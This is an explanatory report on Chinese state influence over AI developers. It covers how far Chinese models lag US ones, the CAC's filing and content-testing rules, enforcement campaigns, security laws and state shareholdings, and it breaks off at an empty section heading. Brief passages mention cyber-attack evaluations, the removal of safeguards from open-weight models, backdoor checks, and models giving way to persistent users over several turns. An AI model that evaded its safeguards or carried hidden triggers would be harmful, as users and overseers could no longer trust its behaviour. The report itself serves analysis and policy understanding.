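# Chinese government influence over AI models and the geopolitics of AI leadership

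## Chinese AI developers and the two worries about them

Chinese companies make some of the world's most capable AI language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, and people in many countries now use them. China is a one-party state in which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) directs the government. Together they are known as the party-state, and they regulate by law what public chatbots in China may say. Governments, researchers and businesses elsewhere have debated the implications since early 2025, when DeepSeek, then a little-known firm in Hangzhou, published a model nearly as capable as the best American ones.

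That argument involves two worries that are easy to confuse. The worry about influence is that the party-state may be shaping the models people already use, so that someone in Nairobi or Lyon who asks about Taiwan gets an answer that suits Beijing, or no answer. The worry about leadership is that a company the party-state can direct might be ahead when AI becomes transformative, meaning able to change the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did.

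Either worry could be well founded even if the other came to little. If every Chinese model discussed the Tiananmen killings of 1989 frankly, a government that could direct the world's leading developer would still hold whatever military or economic advantage the lead brought. Similarly, Chinese models could stay a year behind American ones indefinitely and still carry political omissions to everyone who chose them for their price. Evidence about one worry is therefore little help in judging the other. For example, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested a model called Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and reported two findings that could not have been inferred from each other. It found that the model was the most capable Chinese model up to that time, and that its answers matched about 26% of a list of CCP talking points when the questions were in Chinese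 and 7% when they were in English.

The US government has assigned both worries to CAISI. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, lists among its tasks assessing the state of international AI competition and "malign foreign influence" through adversaries' AI systems. Both worries assume that the party-state can get a company to act for it. Such a company is a state-aligned developer, a term that covers any company, Chinese or not, whose government can make it serve state aims through law, ownership, money or pressure.

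### The companies

Developers that come up repeatedly include DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer; Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models; ByteDance, which built TikTok and runs the Doubao chatbot; and Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that makes the Qwen models and designs its own AI chips. *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Alibaba's main goal is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, and that its chief executive wants 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032.

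Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the fifth, Z.ai, in 2019 under the name Zhipu AI. It makes the GLM models, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, and by mid-July 2026 its market value was $65 billion, about 600 times that revenue.

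These are mostly private firms with commercial reasons for what they do. That does not settle how far the party-state can direct them.

### How developers make and release a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that predicts what comes next in a text. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, computers process an enormous body of web pages, books and code, adjusting the weights to make each prediction a little better. The model picks up grammar and facts, and also the leanings of the text. In post-training, which uses far less data, the developer supplies examples of good answers, scores the model's own attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage shapes how a model answers and what it refuses, and can also make it considerably more capable. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights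 leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot made its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by post-training Kimi K3, which the company had released three months before.

Deployment makes the model available to users. In a hosted service, people reach the model through the developer's own app, website or programming interface. The developer sees what users type, can change or withdraw the model at any time, and can add a service filter, which is software outside the model that blocks questions, search results or answers.

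Anyone may download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A bank that runs Kimi on its own machines sends nothing back to Moonshot, and Moonshot cannot alter that copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists both as benefits of open weights. The institute also warns that users can remove the model's safeguards and that nobody can recall a copy once it is public. The download would not include Moonshot's service filter, but it would include anything that training had put into the weights.

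An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. An outsider would need the data and code to see what a model learned from. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked came with the recipe for its data.

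Many Chinese developers both run a hosted service and publish model weights, and they can stop publishing at any time. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company withheld the weights of its successor, Qwen4-Max, that November.

Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) gives a company that is behind a cheaper way to catch up. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has repeatedly said that it traced large-scale distillation of its models to Chinese labs. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) accepts that some of the Chinese gains came from distillation but notes that nobody outside the companies knows how much.

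### How far behind the Chinese models are

The usual yardstick is the capability lag: how many months after a leading model a rival reaches the same measured ability. CAISI's method for estimating it comes from school examinations, with models as the students and test tasks as the questions. Each model *i* gets an ability θ and each task *j* a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

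$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

so that a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, draws a trend line through the leading American models, and looks for the date at which that line stood where the Chinese model stands now.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and, by this method, placed it about eight months behind the US frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. DeepSeek's model scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, the newest American model, scored 1,260. This difference means GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

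Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It therefore trailed those models by about six months overall and four months in cyber ability.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought it could narrow the gap to "weeks". Days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) was much less favorable. The two institutes gave the model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser and asked it to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while leading US models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).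 The most serious outcome is the ability to run any code on the target machine. The top US models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. The lag was 64 days on release and 93 by December 3, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro then had 337 points, and the overall leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Kimi was ahead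 of the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months more than Kimi.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on November 16. The company said the model beat both Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle. But Qwen4-Max came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks for which Alibaba published results, by the count in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

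The United States leads at the end of 2026, by about three months on the more favorable measures. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own index of capabilities, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four.

### Why the estimates disagree

In the same spring that CAISI measured an eight-month gap between the US and China, Stanford University's annual AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7%, as Business Today (2026) reported. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in scores can take many months to make up when scores bunch together near the top of a scale.

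The choice of tests matters more. DeepSeek reported that V4 was about two months behind the frontier, based on benchmarks the company had picked. CAISI found that V4 scored close to the American models on well-known public tests but much lower on others. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025, public) | 97 | 92 | 100 |
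| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond, public) | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond, built by CAISI) | 32 (estimated from a sample) | 46 | 71 |

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, shows the same split for open-weight models generally, with a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model toward a test they can see, and questions from public tests leak into training data. Outsiders cannot check private tests, which matters with CAISI because NIST describes the center as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. However, CAISI committed to its list of tests before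 seeing any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. UK AISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 also gave results close to CAISI's. UK AISI found a lag of four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, where a model has to keep a plan going for many steps. The institute considers the result for long attacks weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

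The estimated lag can change by months depending on how an index weighs its tests. Artificial Analysis's main index gives 58% of its weight to coding and to agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. On that index, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind. On Epoch AI's index, which adjusts for the difficulty of each test, the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months, partly because Kimi K3 did poorly at advanced mathematics. The Epoch figure is the better guide to general ability, though the Artificial Analysis figure may better reflect what a programmer would notice.

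Hacking is a special case. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in June, yet Kimi K3, a stronger model, looked far behind in July, because the two results measure different things. The four months count back to February, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out with about GLM-5.2's ability, while the July test compared Kimi K3's score with those of the strongest American models at the time. Two of those models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had ever recorded when they came out in April 2026, and the institute cautioned that its estimated lag of four to seven months did not predict how soon open models would match them. GLM-5.2 was far behind these models too. On the same test of Chrome flaws, CAISI scored it at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%. Counting back to when American models had the same ability does not show how far they have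 advanced since. In July, scaling01 instead estimated how long catching up would take, and found that the fastest Chinese labs would need nearly nine months from Mythos Preview's release in April to match its general ability, almost twice the backward-looking figure.

Distillation may be another reason for the unevenness, as the technology news site The Decoder suggested. If the American models that Chinese labs could copy from refuse most requests for attack code, the labs would have little attack code to learn from. Moonshot also deliberately limited the ability of its upgraded Kimi model to carry out cyberattacks, according to *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), a report in the state-run China Daily. A low hacking score for a Chinese model is therefore no longer clear evidence that its developer is behind.

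Epoch AI also estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. News reports often present such figures as the gap between China and the United States, but the two gaps are different, since Alibaba's best model is closed and Amazon's Ergo is open.

Finally, nearly all the estimates count from a model's release date. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, but the public did not get a model of about that strength, Claude Fable 5, until June. For the worry about leadership, what a company can do with a model internally matters more than what it sells. By that measure, the American lead in the first half of 2026 was up to three and a half months longer than release dates suggest. Chinese developers presumably also use their models before release, but how long before is not public.

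## The rules on what a Chinese chatbot may say

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, also regulates chatbots offered to the public in mainland China. It is both a government agency and, under a second name, the office of a CCP commission. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 24 articles that the CAC issued jointly with six other agencies in July 2023 and that took effect that August.

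### The Interim Measures

Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It bans incitement to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, content that endangers national security or harms the nation's image, and the promotion of separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also bans "fake and harmful information". Many democracies prohibit some of these things, but the ban on harming the nation's image goes further and is broad enough to cover a good deal of ordinary political criticism.

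Article 9 makes a provider responsible for its chatbot's output as the producer of that content. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report the matter to the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

Article 21 relies on penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and sets no fines of its own. If those laws don't cover a violation, regulators may warn the company, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Violations that amount to crimes are handled under criminal law.

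The CAC's April 2023 draft was stricter than the final text and required every provider to apply for a security assessment before launch. Article 17 of the final text limits this requirement to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" (Library of Congress, 2023). The draft also gave companies three months to retrain a model once they learned that some content had become illegal. According to the Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, the CAC dropped that deadline and accepted other ways of filtering content.

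The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A laboratory may therefore train an uncensored model for its own research, and a chatbot available only in Europe needs no approval. It is less clear how the Measures apply to publishing a model's weights, because they have no specific rules for open releases, a gap that the Asia Society criticized. Foreign users can still encounter the domestic restrictions if a developer trains one model for both markets.

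### Two filings

Under Article 17, a start-up that wants to launch a chatbot in China must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice it must make two filings, one with the central CAC for the algorithm and one with the provincial CAC for the generative AI service. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, still described this "dual filing" as the current requirement.

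The algorithm filing comes from 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which pick the videos or products a user sees. A company files basic facts about the service and an assessment of its own algorithm, and those rules allow it to do so up to ten working days after launch. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, called this filing largely a formality in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers with direct experience of the process.

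The generative AI filing comes before launch and is much harder. The start-up submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff follow when they label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so that officials can try the unreleased chatbot. The CAC does not publish the questions officials ask, but all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to agreed that content control would be the main concern. If officials dislike the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and officials test it again, which can take several rounds.

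One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail the filing process. A company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again, and some may keep repeating this for a long time. The CAC announces only successful filings, so outsiders cannot work out how many companies gave up. The lawyers disagreed on basic points, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward the documents to Beijing.

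A business that builds its product on another company's approved model faces fewer requirements. For example, a travel agency whose help page calls an approved Qwen model through its API only has to register with the local cyberspace office and display the model's name and filing number.

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed the generative AI filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. The CAC therefore accepted 497 filings in ten months, more than the 446 it accepted in all of 2025. Filing also seems to have become faster. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing officials said in February 2026 that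 one-on-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months.

### Registration or license

Scholars disagree about whether this system amounts to registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, has written that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and no longer need a license before they launch. Matt Sheehan, who studies China's AI policy, has written that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The difference matters because licensing lets the state decide which chatbots are allowed, rather than just keep a record of them.

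The wording of the rules supports Zhang's reading. Article 17 refers to "formalities", and the older rules it cites let a company launch first and file afterwards. But the practice that Bit Wise described supports Sheehan's, since officials test a public chatbot before release and can keep it offline. That account relies on a few unnamed lawyers in 2024, when procedures were changing from month to month, but later enforcement supports it. In 2026 the CAC made failure to file a target of a national campaign against AI abuses. If regulators can remove a service for not filing, and can hold up the filing until they approve of the chatbot's answers, the company effectively needs a license.

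The number of filings is a poor guide to how strict the system is. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China and found that only about 45% had filed successfully. But research institutions had made 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to put them online. Filings have grown rapidly since then, but companies learn what officials want and prepare for it, so the growth does not show that the tests are easy.

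### What the model has to pass

A technical standard explains how to check whether a chatbot upholds socialist values, which the Interim Measures do not. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a first version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024. A *Draft for Feedback* (2024) of a national standard followed that May. The final national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is also titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) and took effect on November 1, 2025.

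The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values and closely follow the bans in Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offenses such as stealing trade secrets, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine.

Political content and discrimination get the most attention. A developer needs a library of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and related risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no keyword quota for the other 14 risks. The developer also writes at least 2,000 general test questions covering all 31 risks, 500 questions that the model must refuse and 500 that it must not refuse, and updates the general and must-refuse questions monthly. It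 then runs these tests:

| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of the listed risks |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% free of the listed risks |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
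| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

If a developer runs all 500 must-refuse questions, the model has to refuse at least 475 of them (95%), so it may answer up to 25. Accounts of the standard often give the requirement as "above 95%", but the wording is "not less than", so exactly 475 is enough. With the minimum sample of 300, the model may answer up to 15. A model that would answer 7% of all such questions still has about a one-in-ten chance of passing this smaller test by luck.

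A model cannot pass by refusing everything about China. The test includes questions it must not refuse, with at least 20 on each of several subjects, including the country's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". The state wants these subjects discussed within limits, which fits the CCP's wider policy of information guidance, or steering public opinion through framing and omission as well as deletion. Under the standard, developers should also make answers accurate, which includes conforming to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". A developer could satisfy that clause on a disputed political question by having the model give the official view.

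The 90% rule for general questions applies to the model's raw output, before any other software processes it. As written, the rule therefore requires developers to change the model itself, not just add a filter to the service. The standard also requires providers to screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content.

### What changed in the final standard

The final standard keeps all the best-known figures from the 2024 versions: the 31 risks, the minimum sizes for the keyword library and the question banks, and the pass marks.

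The main changes were deletions. The February 2024 document instructed companies that build on another firm's foundation model to use one that had already been filed, which some readers took as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama. It also instructed developers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons. The May 2024 draft dropped both passages, along with a ban on training with information that China blocks. That draft still required companies to assess the supply chain for their chips, but the final standard does not.

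The most notable addition for users outside China is a requirement, absent from the 2024 versions, that the question banks cover every language the service supports. The standard names English as an example. The developer of a multilingual model can no longer meet the standard by testing it only in Chinese, although nothing requires the model to do equally well in each language.

The final version also tells developers to check models for backdoors, meaning hidden behavior that a secret trigger sets off. It extends the rules to models that run on a phone, which must check their output against a keyword list even when offline and update the list when the phone reconnects. Developers once had to have labeling rules for all 31 risks, but this is now only a recommendation.

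### How much the tests prove

The standard is recommended, so it does not legally bind companies. But it is written to support the filing process, and a company that ignored it would have little to show the CAC. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, described compliance with the 2024 draft as necessary but not sufficient for approval, because officials also run their own tests.

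Developers run the standard's tests themselves, and they write the questions, draw the sample and judge the answers. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders said that essentially nobody had. Each test consists of one question and one answer, and nobody has to try to trick the model over a long conversation, so a model could pass and still give way to a persistent user.

The paperwork may also be unreliable. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing said companies could train on prohibited data and hide it from regulators, and several lawyers thought the rules on tracing data would be hard to enforce. In a note on its translation of the final standard, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

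However, NetEase, a Chinese technology company, told developers that provincial offices often expect better results than the standard requires. It recommended a refusal rate of at least 97%, which would allow 15 failures in 500 instead of 25. It also recommended a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. NetEase sells compliance services, so it benefits when the requirements look demanding, but its advice is consistent with what the lawyers said about repeated retraining.

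Companies also try to change the rules. In April 2024 Alibaba publicly asked for a more open attitude to training data, with fewer controls on the data and more on a model's output. The request makes commercial sense, because discarding data can make a model worse at everything, while blocking an answer affects only that answer. Alibaba's cloud division later helped to draft the final standard, as did DeepSeek, Huawei's cloud division and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The standard's numerical limits on training data stayed the same, but the draft published the month after Alibaba's request dropped the ban on training with blocked information.

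### Enforcement since 2025

The CAC enforces its rules partly through campaigns called "Clear and Bright" (清朗). On April 30, 2025, it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, according to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*. The first phase dealt with illegal AI products, and by late June the authorities had acted against more than 3,500 of them, removed 960,000 pieces of content and closed nearly 3,700 accounts (MLex, *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative*, 2025). TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the targets in Shanghai included unregistered AI services, apps that undress people in photographs, and tools that copy faces or voices without permission.

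A second AI campaign began in April 2026. In its first phase the authorities acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, about four times as many as in the first phase of the 2025 campaign. The list of targets in 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a notice on the CAC's website, starts with failure to file or register a model. According to the notice, Huawei responded by adding a check for filings to its app store, which lets a private company stop an unapproved chatbot before it reaches users. The notice also reports that Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and that Zhipu built models to catch users who reverse the meaning of a request over several turns of conversation. In September the regulators told the makers of Doubao, Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Baidu's ERNIE to check their services for content harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条*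 (2026).

These totals are a poor measure of political censorship. Much of the content was fraud, impersonation or fabricated news, which governments elsewhere also try to stop. In February 2026, for example, the authorities penalized 13,421 accounts over unlabeled AI-generated material, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The campaigns do show that the CAC can get a quick response from any AI company in the country. Most political control happens earlier and isn't counted in such figures, because a model trained to refuse a question produces no content for the authorities to delete.

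The newest rules cover AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend, partner or relative. The CAC and four other agencies published them in April 2026, and they took effect on July 15. The law firm Latham & Watkins says they are meant to protect users from emotional dependence and psychological harm. They also restrict political content, and the first prohibition is on material that endangers national security or honor, or incites subversion or separatism, as 郭 (2026) reported in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users must send the provincial CAC a security assessment, according to 张 and 蔡 (2026) in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规*.

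When the rules were still a draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that their effect would depend on whether they covered only AI companions or nearly all chatbots. It noted that Chinese regulators tend to write general rules and leave the definitions to later technical standards. The final rules exclude customer service, question answering and work assistants if they involve no sustained emotional interaction, according to 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026).

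Companies still had to guess what counts as emotional. On the day the rules took effect, Doubao and Qwen shut down the feature that let users build their own AI characters. Yuanbao had removed a similar one two weeks earlier. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, said the definition was vague enough that companies would rather suspend a service than risk a violation (宋 and 温, 2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长” 专家详解大厂“急刹车”后还有哪些难题*).

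## Other ways the state can steer an AI company

Chatbot approval controls what a model may tell the public in China. Other laws and practices cover who owns the developer, what data it must hand over, where its staff may travel and what it may sell abroad. Some of these are documented in published rules or company filings, while others appear only in news reports that cite unnamed sources. The most alarming possibility, that a developer secretly works for the intelligence services, is mainly an inference from the wording of laws.

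### What security law can demand

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law, passed in June 2017, requires all organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to protect any intelligence secrets they learn. An agency that wanted DeepSeek's record of a foreign user's questions could cite this article, and the public would probably never hear of it because of the duty of secrecy.

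The 2015 National Security Law obliges companies and citizens in China to assist all security agencies, according to a bulletin from the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), which cautions against relying on the bulletin for legal analysis. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical help. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when those agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation, though the agencies must first get approval. In 2023, China widened its Counterespionage Law to cover any documents or data related to national security interests, rather than only state secrets and intelligence, according to another bulletin from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023).

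Commentators disagree about how much of this a company could refuse. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, takes the strongest view, that Article 7 compels Chinese citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. That goes well beyond the text, which mentions assistance and limits it to what the law allows. But the limit may not protect anyone in practice, and a company's lawyers could not safely advise it to refuse. The authorities can detain or prosecute people who "obstruct" intelligence work, and as Lawfare pointed out, the law neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from a failure to help.

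Others doubt that the 2017 law changed much. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* says it codified existing practice but also added significant new principles. CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law* notes that the Counterespionage and Cybersecurity Laws had already granted similar powers. If so, repealing Article 7 would not free a Chinese developer from these demands.

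It is less clear whether the duty applies to companies operating abroad. In an exchange on openparliament.ca, a Canadian member of parliament told a witness that the law binds all Chinese nationals "at home and abroad", quoting Articles 7 and 10. Article 10 mentions work abroad, but it concerns what the intelligence agencies may do. Article 7 neither sets a territorial limit nor explicitly applies worldwide.

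For an AI company, this legal question probably matters less than where the data and the people who control it are located. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Increasingly Global Legal Reach* (2023) argues that the party-state can compel Chinese firms to provide data that their platforms collect from citizens of other countries. If an engineer in Hangzhou can open a database of European users' chats, Chinese police can reach that engineer regardless of where the law's duties formally end. When customers run an open-weight model themselves, their chats don't go into that database.

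None of this proves that an agency has made such a demand. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of covertly passing American users' data to the CCP (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). CyberScoop reported that the committee also pointed to the company's place in a state-sponsored technology corridor in Hangzhou and its ties to Zhejiang Lab. Such ties show contact with the state, which is common for technology firms in China, but they are weak evidence of espionage.

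### Party organizations and special shares

The CCP's constitution calls for a party organization in any company with three or more party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. In a private firm, its role is to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law, but it has no formal right to decide what the company builds. Informal influence is possible but difficult to measure from outside. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a report from a commercial data firm, found only seven CCP members on a 2025 list of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. The seven were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive.

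The state can also buy a very small stake that carries special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, among them a fund linked to the CAC, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance has said it needed the arrangement to hold Chinese media licenses. A fund linked to the CAC took a similar 1% stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary in 2023. The stakes are in businesses that run news and video in China, so they show that the state wants a say over domestic media, but the claim that the same directors also influence model development is an inference.

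### State money

WireScreen traced the owners of leading AI start-ups through Chinese corporate filings in August 2026, following each fund back to the people or bodies behind it. It found founders in charge and very different amounts of state money:

| Developer | Founders' share | Government bodies' share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 30.2%, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |

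The figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their Chinese operating companies. Moonshot's direct share register lists no government body, but WireScreen found eighteen that hold stakes through investment funds. The largest of these holders is the national pension fund, with 7.4%. A pension fund has ordinary reasons to want shares in a fast-growing company, and a stake held through several layers of funds may give it little say in how the company is run.

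The size of a stake can mislead, as DeepSeek's first outside funding round shows. The round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) in June 2026. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in roughly 20 billion yuan, the internet company Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. A national AI fund supplied far less. Yet according to the reported terms that WireScreen describes, the commercial investors accepted non-voting shares, which left the state fund's 0.28% as the only outside stake with voting rights. The fund cannot outvote Liang. Its stake may still give the state a seat at meetings or early notice of decisions, but the percentages alone do not establish that.

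State investors then supplied about 27% of DeepSeek's second round of 105.5 billion yuan, up from 2% of the first, according to 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, which relays figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Their contribution rose from about 1 billion yuan to more than 28 billion. The investors included the state telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom and the insurer China Life. According to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the partnership through which the new investors bought in holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. If state investors own 27% of that partnership, their new stake is about 4.7% of the company, and Liang would still hold around two thirds.

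Zhipu relied on city governments much earlier. In one month in early 2025, it raised 300 million yuan from a fund backed by Chengdu, 500 million from a company owned by the city of Zhuhai, and 1 billion in a separate round that included a Hangzhou city fund, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Caixin Global's *China’s Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) reported another investment that July.

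The government guidance funds behind such deals have received commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, though that money covers many industries besides AI. Two ministries set up a 60-billion-yuan national fund for AI in January 2025. The conditions attached to state money are often local or financial. City officials, who change posts every three to five years, want companies to invest in their city before their posting ends. Private managers who invest state money want it back soon, and more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a clause that can force a company to buy back an investor's shares if it misses a target. The founder is personally liable about two thirds of the time. This gives investors a strong hold over founders, though they use it mainly to recover their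 money.

In a November 2026 report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee said that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing were helping Chinese developers bear heavy losses. A developer that depends on cheap state computing or ministry contracts would have good reason to avoid offending officials, even without being ordered to. How much each developer depends on either is unclear. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) found that Chinese AI firms rely heavily on share sales and bank loans. Rhodium expects any increase in state-led investment to go to chips rather than to the leading AI labs.

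### Staff and takeovers

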